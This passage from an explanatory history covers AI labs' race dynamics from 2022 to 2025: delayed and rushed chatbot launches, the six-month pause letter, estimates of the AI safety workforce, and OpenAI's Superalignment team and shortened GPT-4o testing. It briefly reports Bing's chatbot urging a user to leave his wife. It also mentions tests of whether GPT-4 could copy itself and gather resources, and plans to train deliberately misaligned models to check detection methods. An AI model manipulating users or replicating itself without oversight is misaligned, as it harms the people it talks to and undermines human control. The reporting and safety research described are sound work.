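Anthropic's answer to the first point was mostly about its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection if shareholders sue them for not maximising profits. It was also setting up a trust, with no financial stake in the company's success, that would eventually choose three of its five directors. These arrangements make it easier for directors to choose caution, but they don't reduce what the company could lose by it.

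Whether Anthropic made the race worse depends partly on what would have happened without it. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and given it a longer lead, which in the 2013 model would have let OpenAI take more precautions. Or another company, perhaps a less careful one, might have taken Anthropic's place.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That October, researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined releases of language models in a paper on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that are credible because the sender would lose something by breaking its word. They counted the delay in releasing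 Claude as a signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

By delaying, Anthropic probably gave up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot, which is evidence against the view that competitive pressure always outweighs caution. But the delay lasted only until other companies had released comparable systems. Anthropic's explanation is also unusually direct evidence that rivals' releases can change a careful developer's timing, because it comes from the company rather than from unnamed employees.

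### ChatGPT and the alarm at Google

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that anyone could try on the web. It ran on an older model than GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained but not released. In February 2023 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported, citing people with knowledge of OpenAI, that its executives had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared that rivals would release chatbots first. According to Roose, they also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4.

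OpenAI had another reason for releasing systems early, a strategy it calls iterative deployment. It argues that society adapts better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one sudden leap, and that developers learn from how people use each one. Altman traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019 over fears that he now considers misplaced. According to the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, he had "zero regrets" about ChatGPT and thought releasing it had been a public service. Both motives may have influenced the release. Roose's report is evidence that rivals affected the date, but it relies on unnamed sources, and those rivals had not yet launched anything.

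Google had been more reluctant to release a chatbot. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* recounts that two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built one and asked the company to give outside researchers access. They also tried to get it into the Google Assistant and later pressed for a public version. Google's leaders worried about the "reputational risk" of rushing out such a tool, according to MIT Technology Review (2023). Google also had the leading search engine to protect, and no popular chatbot yet threatened it.

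ChatGPT changed that within weeks. In December, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (22 December 2022). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reassigned teams to develop and release AI products, with a May conference in mind, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reported that the two founders also came in to discuss strategy. Pichai later said that the phrase wasn't his, but Fortune's *Google’s search dominance made it complacent until now* (2023) noted that he did not deny that somebody had declared a code red.

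The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January that six current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster after ChatGPT's release. The article and the *New York Times* both described a proposed "green lane" at Google that would shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms from its products. Employees at Meta had circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approvals.

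On 6 February Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, and started testing it with a limited group. Two days later the press noticed that Bard had made a factual error about a NASA telescope in Google's publicity. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 8 per cent, according to an Associated Press report in the Arizona Daily Star. Investors were also unimpressed by a Google event in Paris that day. They punished Google for looking slow as well as for the careless mistake.

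Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. 9to5Google's *Googlers say Bard AI is ‘useless’* describes a later Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current or former employees. One employee had called Bard a "pathological liar", and others said its advice on scuba diving and landing a plane could cause serious injury or death. Almost 7,000 people saw an internal message that an employee posted in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* adds that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled her team's risk assessment in March, shortly before the launch. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental release.

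Bloomberg's sources tied these decisions to the competition. They said the code red had changed the leadership's appetite for risk, and that managers expected the public to forgive a product's faults as long as Google called it an "experiment", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*. Pichai rejected the idea that this was simply a race, writing in the *Financial Times* that May that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", as quoted by PYMNTS.

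Google is the best-supported example from this period of a company changing its behaviour because of a rival's launch. It had held back its own technology before ChatGPT came out, then hurried to release it. Several groups of employees gave similar accounts, and the Bloomberg reporters also had documents. It is less certain how much safety work Google gave up. A proposal to shorten reviews doesn't prove that any particular review became shorter, and some employees would probably have opposed the launch even after a longer review.

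Companies kept reacting to each other in this way. In December 2025, Altman declared his own "code red" because Google's Gemini models were gaining on OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft released a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Bing was a distant second to Google in search, and the speed of the launch surprised Google, according to Mollman (2023). Microsoft had more search business to gain than Google and less to lose, so it had less reason to be cautious about search.

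Users soon found that long conversations could produce hostile or bizarre replies. In one such conversation, Roose received declarations of love and messages urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting users to five questions per conversation. Critics said Microsoft might not have studied long conversations closely enough in its rush to be the first big technology company with such a chatbot. More laboratory testing might have caught the problem, according to GBH's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

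Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Microsoft had tested an early prototype called Sydney in India and other smaller markets, but hadn't had enough time to erase that name from the system before the launch. His remark shows that Microsoft put its launch date ahead of a small repair, but not that it chose the date because of Google or that it knew about the more serious faults and ignored them. Microsoft may have expected people to ask only a few short questions, as they do with a search engine.

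Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft announced the new Bing, which suggests that the companies were watching each other. But Microsoft must have started preparing Bing long before that, so the dates alone don't show that it launched Bing earlier because of Bard.

### The months spent testing GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card, describes what the company did in between. From August, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to look for dangerous behaviour. It used what they found to improve the model and its safeguards.

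The experts had access to an early version with few safety measures, which gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than the version OpenAI released. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI's staff tested the launch version for weaknesses on 10 March, four days before the release, but they had tested similar versions earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were limited and "remain brittle in some cases".

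OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4, partly because it feared the release might provoke other developers to hurry and lower their standards. It asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect racing between developers. They predicted that waiting a further six months would slow the race down. OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

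A company that cared only about speed would not have held back a finished model for so long. But some of the work, such as the training on human ratings, also had commercial value, so OpenAI might have spent part of that time on it even without concern about safety. For the first three months, ChatGPT had not been released, and OpenAI faced no pressure from a popular chatbot to hurry.

Members of the public were also using GPT-4 before its official release. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version for five weeks. The first users therefore began using it about a month before OpenAI tested the launch version, and some of the behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft came from the model OpenAI was still preparing.

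The forecasters' prediction shows that OpenAI knew waiting longer might ease the race and still decided against it, but not why. OpenAI may have feared losing its lead, or it may have judged that the benefits of releasing GPT-4 outweighed the effect on its rivals.

### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, which outside experts would then audit. They did not ask for a halt to all AI research or for companies to withdraw chatbots already on sale.

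The signatories wanted a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on every major developer, to get around the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues had described. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies could not arrange one quickly.

The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time it became widely known a week later, and the total eventually passed 30,000. The institute removed a few early signatures that were fake.

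Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped to found Google's main AI research group, called the pause a terrible idea. He thought it would hold back useful applications and that only governments could enforce it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said it would benefit China. Ng's objection about enforcement and Schmidt's about China both concern developers who would keep going while others stopped. The signatories had hoped to avoid this problem by including everyone in the pause.

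Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, whose research the letter had cited, argued that it focused on imagined future systems and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose how they built their systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He argued in *Time* magazine that nobody would solve the alignment problem in six months, and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

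Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was close to what the signatories had asked for, but he did not present it as a response to them or promise to wait six months.

None of the leading developers announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as a rival to GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 2 to the general public on 11 July. The next day Musk announced xAI, a new company to compete with OpenAI, less than four months after the letter he had signed came out.

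The letter did not produce the joint halt its signatories wanted, though it may still have influenced the public debate. Instead, companies made promises separately. OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to alignment research in July, and Anthropic promised in September to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models.

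## 2020 to 2025: Counting the people who work on AI safety

By the time the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, people were already citing an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI safety. The estimate comes from two counts that appeared in 2022, one by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and the other by Stephen McAleese, who updated his work in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The counts agree partly because 80,000 Hours used McAleese's figures as one of its inputs.

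Earlier estimates were rougher. Vox reported that about 50 people were working full-time in 2020 on technical AI safety, which means research on AI systems themselves, as opposed to policy, law or campaigning. In 2022, one forum post gave 100 to 200 and another gave about 150. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were 100 researchers, in about ten groups of about ten, up from about 30 in 2017.

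### Where the figure of 400 came from

80,000 Hours first estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It was 90 per cent confident that the number was between 100 and 1,500. In December it raised the estimate to 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* explains that the increase came from a better method rather than from growth in the field.

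The estimate counts only the time that researchers, engineers and others spent working directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance. It leaves out people who were still training for such jobs, and machine learning engineers who built systems that safety researchers might use but that had another main purpose. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, with a range of 2 to 2,357.

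80,000 Hours reached 400 by combining three estimates. The figures in brackets are its 90 per cent ranges.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical safety | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| A method devised by the researcher Gavin Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

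It took the geometric mean of each column by multiplying the three figures together and taking the cube root. One high figure raises a geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average. The result is 312 technical people and 107 others, or 419 in all.

Leech's technical figure was the highest because it included a share of academic computer science. The other two relied mainly on organisations known for AI safety, which makes it easy to miss university researchers who work on the subject outside them.

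The database had problems too. A later copy of AI Watch lists 9,061 positions, of which 6,172 have no end date, either because the person may still have the job or because nobody recorded when they left. Critics also complained that it lacked several well-known researchers and whole organisations. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it might have missed some people and counted others twice. It spent about two days on the new estimate and doubted that more work would change anybody's decisions.

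People soon cited the figure without these qualifications. In March 2024 a forum contributor asked what had happened to the "only 400 people" number and dated it to 2020. McAleese replied with a link to his 2022 post.

### McAleese's first list

McAleese's 400 people included about 300 technical researchers and 100 who did other safety research, such as work on policy. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He therefore excluded research on biased software or self-driving car safety, some of which would fit a wider definition.

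He listed organisations and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff worked on safety at each. His best sources were the organisations' own staff pages and people who worked there. Where he lacked those, he used publications and LinkedIn. To find people outside the listed organisations, he looked up those who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in the previous six months. This added about 80 people, more than a quarter of his technical total.

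The other 100 were harder to count. One reader of the list argued for about 55, because several of the institutes on it had only a few people who studied AI safety. McAleese removed two organisations, lowered the figures for others and added a group for researchers he had missed, but the total still rounded to about 100. He also wrote that the number of full-time safety researchers was still about 100, as a conservative order-of-magnitude estimate.

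### The 2025 count

In September 2025 McAleese repeated the exercise and estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then looked at each one's website, team page, LinkedIn and publications. His final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess based on this information". The totals are sums of these guesses rather than a census, and readers can check each guess.

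His text and tables don't quite match. The text gives 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, of which 67 organisations with 604 FTEs were still active. The technical table has 69 rows. Their FTEs add up to 629, or 604 without three groups that had closed, but the total printed underneath is 645. That total comes from an earlier version, which listed one organisation twice until a reader noticed. The non-technical table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, while the text gives 49 and 500. These differences are too small to affect the rounded figures.

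Anthropic has 40 full-time-equivalent technical staff on the list, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Together the three companies employ 85 of the 604, or 14 per cent. The largest employer is the AI Security Institute, a British government body, with 50. OpenAI has as many as one academic group at Cambridge University, and about half as many as Goodfire, a young company that studies the inner workings of AI models. More than half of the groups on the list have five people or fewer.

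The largest entry in the non-technical half is the European AI Office, a regulator with 50 FTEs. Others are think tanks and grant-makers, and the organisations that McAleese classifies as advocacy have 79 FTEs in total. These people may help to make AI safer, but regulators and campaigners are not researchers, so the technical count of 604 is the better figure to compare with the number of capability researchers.

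### Is the count too low?

Several readers thought McAleese's count was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that it covered only people at AI safety organisations, so it missed academics who work on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. The researcher estimated that the centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while McAleese had counted 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

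McAleese accepted much of this. He said the count would miss, for example, someone who calls himself a language model researcher and divides his time between measuring models' abilities and developing alignment methods. For the large companies, he had looked at research agendas and publications and included teams that worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, which is research into how models work inside. He agreed that he might have underestimated the numbers at fast-growing companies, and that many of their other employees might do safety work part-time.

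If the whole list were too low by the same proportions as the two corrected entries, the true technical total would be between 800 and 1,100. That range is probably too high, because people are more likely to write in when a count omits their colleagues than when it includes too many.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he estimated more than 100 for the same year. If he kept finding people he had missed, the commenter reasoned, he might now be undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese answered that he had added organisations, but had also changed how he estimated past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size, whereas in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its current size. Google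 DeepMind's 30 people are therefore counted in every year since the company was founded in 2010. Much of the upward revision came from this assumption, and that part is not evidence that he had missed people.

The count also had errors in the other direction. The non-technical list has 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to the most advanced AI. McAleese said he could lower the entry, but the table still has 25.

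80,000 Hours, the source of the old figure of 400, now estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. The estimate appears in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), which 80,000 Hours first published in July 2025 and has since updated. It considers 1,100 a likely undercount because McAleese included only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. That is not entirely accurate, since his list includes regulators, general AI policy institutes and ordinary university research groups, but he did mostly look for organisations with a known interest in the subject.

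80,000 Hours does not explain how it arrived at a few thousand, and it notes that not all of these people work on AI systems that seek power, the subject of the article. It repeats the estimate in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which also covers dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and small groups using AI to seize power. The new figure is roughly ten times the 300 that the organisation gives for 2022. Some of that growth is real, but some comes from a wider definition, and 80,000 Hours had replaced the 300 with 400 before the end of that year. McAleese's list remains the most recent count that shows who is included.

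### Three hundred against a hundred thousand

On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the blog post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). He compared about 300 alignment researchers with plausibly 100,000 capability researchers, or roughly 300 capability researchers for every alignment researcher.

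He took the 300 from "a recent post" on technical AI safety researchers, presumably McAleese's, and found it plausible "if we're counting generously". For the 100,000, he started from the 30,000 people who attended the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. He reasoned that if one conference attracted that many, at least 100,000 people plausibly worked on machine learning and AI in total, but he offered no calculation for this.

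He also renamed both groups in his summary. He called the technical safety researchers alignment researchers, although many of them did other kinds of safety work, and he called everyone who did research on machine learning or AI a capability researcher. The 100,000 would include people who use machine learning to study proteins or predict the weather, people who test models for bias, and the safety researchers themselves.

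The estimate dated back to at least 2022, when Todd wrote that more than 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities. McAleese disagreed at the time and, without giving a number, said his own figure would be far lower because he would count only researchers who "push the state-of-the-art forward".

Aschenbrenner thought that OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers, but that few excellent researchers specialised in the problem. If he was right, the shortage at that time had at least as much to do with the supply of people as with competition between companies.

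### Other ways to count capability researchers

ICML 2021 was an unusual conference to base an estimate on because it took place entirely online, so people could attend without travelling (AIhub, *What's coming up at #ICML2021?*, 2021). Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) attributes that year's jump in ICML's attendance mainly to the online format. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) found that attendance at nine major conferences almost doubled in 2020, when most of them moved online. If going online doubled ICML's attendance too, about 15,000 people would have attended in an ordinary year.

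Even an accurate attendance figure is a poor count of researchers. Students, recruiters and curious engineers register for conferences, and many researchers don't attend. Adding up attendance at several conferences doesn't help, because many people go to more than one.

The number of AI researchers can also be estimated from the papers they publish. The AI Index counted 34,736 AI-related papers in 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, up from 5,478 in 2015. The number of people who wrote them depends on the average number of authors per paper and papers per author. With four authors per paper, for example, there would have been about 69,000 authors if each wrote two papers on average, or about 139,000 if each wrote one. Aschenbrenner's 100,000 is therefore a plausible estimate of how many people publish on AI. But many authors are students or scientists from other fields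 who spend little of their time on AI, and some of the most important capability research takes place in companies that don't publish it.

The companies' own staff are closer to what people usually mean when they talk about a race. Aschenbrenner put OpenAI at about 400 employees, and guessed that DeepMind had more than 1,000 and Anthropic somewhat more than 100. The total of about 1,500 includes lawyers, salespeople and safety researchers, but leaves out Google's other AI laboratory (Google Brain), Meta, Microsoft, every Chinese company and every university.

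Each of these figures gives a different ratio when divided by the same 300 technical safety researchers:

| Who counts as a capability researcher | Number | For each safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who does AI research (Aschenbrenner's guess) | 100,000 | 333 |
| Authors of AI papers in 2020 (four per paper, two papers each) | 69,000 | 230 |
| People who attended ICML in 2021 | 30,000 | 100 |
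| Half of that attendance, to allow for the online format | 15,000 | 50 |
| All staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in early 2023 | 1,500 | 5 |

The highest ratio is 67 times the lowest, although every row uses the same number of safety researchers. Disagreement about McAleese's list matters much less, because even if he had missed half the field, the ratios would fall only by half.

The extreme rows are also the least fair comparisons. Aschenbrenner's row divides everybody who does AI research by a narrow group of safety specialists. Leech's method is a closer match for that broad group because it looks for safety work across academic computer science. The top of its range, 1,848 technical FTEs, would bring 333 to 1 down to 54 to 1. The last row has the opposite fault: it compares safety researchers everywhere with the staff of three companies. Within those companies, Aschenbrenner's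 rough figures imply between 26 and 41 employees for every person working on alignment.

A middle estimate would compare everyone doing technical safety research with only those people whose work makes frontier models more capable, wherever they are employed. The second group presumably has far more than 1,500 people and far fewer than 100,000, but nobody in this debate has produced a figure. Safety researchers are outnumbered on any of these definitions, though the evidence does not establish whether the ratio is closer to 10 to 1 or to 100 to 1. The figure of 300 to 1 is a guess based on attendance at an online conference, not a measurement.

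The capability workforce has grown since 2023, so updating the ratio for 2025 requires new figures for both sides. Using the 2023 figure of 100,000 with the larger safety figures for 2025 makes the gap appear to have narrowed. The ratio is 166 to 1 with McAleese's 604, and 33 to 1 with 3,000, one reading of "a few thousand". If the capability workforce grew by 30 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, it would have reached 169,000, and the ratio to McAleese's 604 would be 280 to 1. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees by 2025, five times McAleese's technical total for the whole world.

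### Whether the gap is growing

A ratio of two growing groups depends on which grows faster. If the capability workforce grows at a yearly rate c and the safety workforce at a rate s, the ratio between them is multiplied every year by

(1 + c) / (1 + s)

and the number of years it takes to double is

ln 2 / ln((1 + c) / (1 + s))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The starting ratio does not appear in the formula, so the calculation is the same whether there are 10 or 300 capability researchers for each safety researcher.

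McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his technical list and found growth of 21 per cent a year from 2010 to 2025, which is the value used here for s. The number of organisations grew by 24 per cent a year. A commenter on his post suggested 30 to 40 per cent for c. If c is 30 per cent, the ratio is multiplied by 1.30 / 1.21, or about 1.07, each year and doubles in 9.7 years. If c is 40 per cent, it doubles in 4.8 years.

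The commenter inferred the range of 30 to 40 per cent a year from a few indicators. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, which is 78 per cent a year and well above the range. Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and tripling in four years is growth of 32 per cent a year. The yearly number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years, or grown by about 41 per cent a year. The AI Index's count of papers on arXiv grew by about 45 per cent a year between 2015 and 2020.

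These figures may all exaggerate the growth in the number of capability researchers. A company that starts selling a popular chatbot hires sales and support staff as well as scientists, so its headcount can rise faster than its research team. The number of papers can grow faster than the number of authors if each author writes more. Three successful companies are also not a fair sample of an industry in which others have shrunk or closed. The range is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement of the workforce.

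The 21 per cent growth rate is also less reliable than it looks, because McAleese gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded. His curve therefore shows when organisations started, not when they hired people. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI that year, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. If the early figures are too high, the true growth rate is higher than 21 per cent. His 2022 model, in which organisations grew from one person, gave 28 per cent.

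The same data can support quite different rates. The organisations that had been founded by 2022 account for 386 FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list. Growth from 386 to 604 in three years is only 16 per cent a year. But in 2022 itself he had counted about 300, and growth from 300 to 600 is 26 per cent a year. If the non-technical people are included, his two totals are 400 and 1,100, which is 40 per cent a year. The conclusion changes with the rate:

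| Growth of the safety field | Capability grows 30% a year | Capability grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (2025 list, from 2022 to 2025) | Ratio doubles in 6 years | Ratio doubles in 4 years |
| 21% (McAleese's curve, from 2010 to 2025) | Doubles in 10 years | Doubles in 5 years |
| 26% (his 2022 and 2025 technical totals) | Doubles in 22 years | Doubles in 7 years |
| 40% (his 2022 and 2025 totals for all safety work) | Halves in 9 years | Stays the same |

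The last row probably overstates the safety field's growth. McAleese searched for more non-technical organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the increase from 100 to 500 comes from the longer list rather than from new people. The longer 2025 technical list also inflates the growth in the third row, but another difference reduces it. The 2022 total included about 80 people from outside the listed organisations, and McAleese did not repeat that search in 2025.

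For technical researchers alone, the gap was therefore more likely to be widening than narrowing. But the estimate that it would double in five to ten years relies on a commenter's inference and a curve that McAleese drew through his own guesses, and it assumes that both growth rates stay constant. Training programmes could quickly change the rate for safety. By one unpublished estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026 alone, several times the number of people on McAleese's technical list, though many may not find jobs in the field.

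The ratio of capability workers to safety workers can grow even while safety research expands rapidly. At 21 per cent a year, 604 technical safety researchers would become nearly 1,600 in five years. If the capability workforce grew at 40 per cent a year, it would become more than five times as large over the same period, and the ratio would double. A single decision by a large company could also outweigh several years of the trend. If one moved 200 engineers from capability to safety, McAleese's technical total would rise by a third.

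## 2024 and 2025: Departures, shorter testing and rules that yield to rivals

OpenAI had announced a large shift towards safety in July 2023, though it involved computing power more than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

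OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that training on human ratings would not be enough for AI systems much smarter than people, because humans can't reliably judge the work of such systems. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. The team also planned to train models with bad aims to check that its methods could detect them. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

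### The 20 per cent pledge

The pledge was open to interpretation. It covered 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's supply later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4 per cent of the new total. OpenAI pledged the compute to a problem rather than a particular team, and it expected many teams to contribute. It also gave no schedule. One person familiar with the team said its members never learned whether they would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little until the fourth year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

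Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. Leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

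The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

When OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, it could have argued that it still had more than three years to keep its promise, but leaving most of the compute until the fourth year would have made little sense if the aim was to solve the problem by then. Its refusals of the team's requests for chips are harder to defend, because by these accounts the team had far less than any plausible share at the time. However, the evidence comes from anonymous sources who sympathised with the team, and OpenAI did not publish figures that would settle the question.

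### The departures of 2024

Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike thought the team had too little say over the company's work, and that disagreements about this had reached a "breaking point". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

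Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach to safety that concentrated on testing the models OpenAI was developing, rather than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. On this account, the company was reorganising safety work rather than abandoning it, and some companies do get better results when specialists work alongside the engineers whose products they check.

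Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then, after Altman's return, stopped working at the office. He had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, a quarrel inside the company caused much of the shortage. Commercial pressure is a more likely explanation if OpenAI had preferred other uses for its chips all along, as the other source's account implies.

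More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and described a chilling effect on anyone who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

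Kokotajlo's "nearly half" refers to a small group within OpenAI's safety staff. It leaves out the people who worked on the safety of existing products, for instance by stopping ChatGPT from helping to write malware. Kokotajlo made the estimate four months after he left, and it doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired. He acknowledged that some former Superalignment members were doing similar work on other teams. Still, his figure of 16 is close to the 15 technical safety staff that McAleese attributed to OpenAI a year later.

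Employees left OpenAI for different reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder, joined Anthropic in August to focus on alignment, and said publicly that a lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. Others may have had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change it.

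Leike also joined Anthropic, before the end of May, to lead a team with much the same purpose. His departure from OpenAI therefore did not reduce the total number of safety researchers. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, suggested that a commitment to safety might come to help a company recruit. Competition for researchers would then reward caution, even if competition for customers did not.

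### One week to test GPT-4o

In the same week as the resignations, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text. It was the first major model to which the company applied its Preparedness Framework, which it had recently introduced to address catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed these tests into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The staff had expected the model to pass, but they complained that OpenAI treated the tests as an afterthought.

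A member of OpenAI's preparedness team acknowledged to the newspaper that the timing was "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its method, but maintained that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The team had practised for several weeks beforehand and arranged for human testers in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April its leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

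OpenAI had prepared a replacement model, which suggests that the test was not just for show. But the fallback protected the launch date as well as the public, because OpenAI could launch on schedule whatever the testers found. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, that it would have little time to read them. A week may be enough time to run a set of tests but not to investigate an odd result.

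A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some of the model's audio and visual features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. None of the people quoted blamed a particular competitor for the date. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it wanted to announce first. The schedule alone can't show how much later the launch would have been without Google.

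### From months to days

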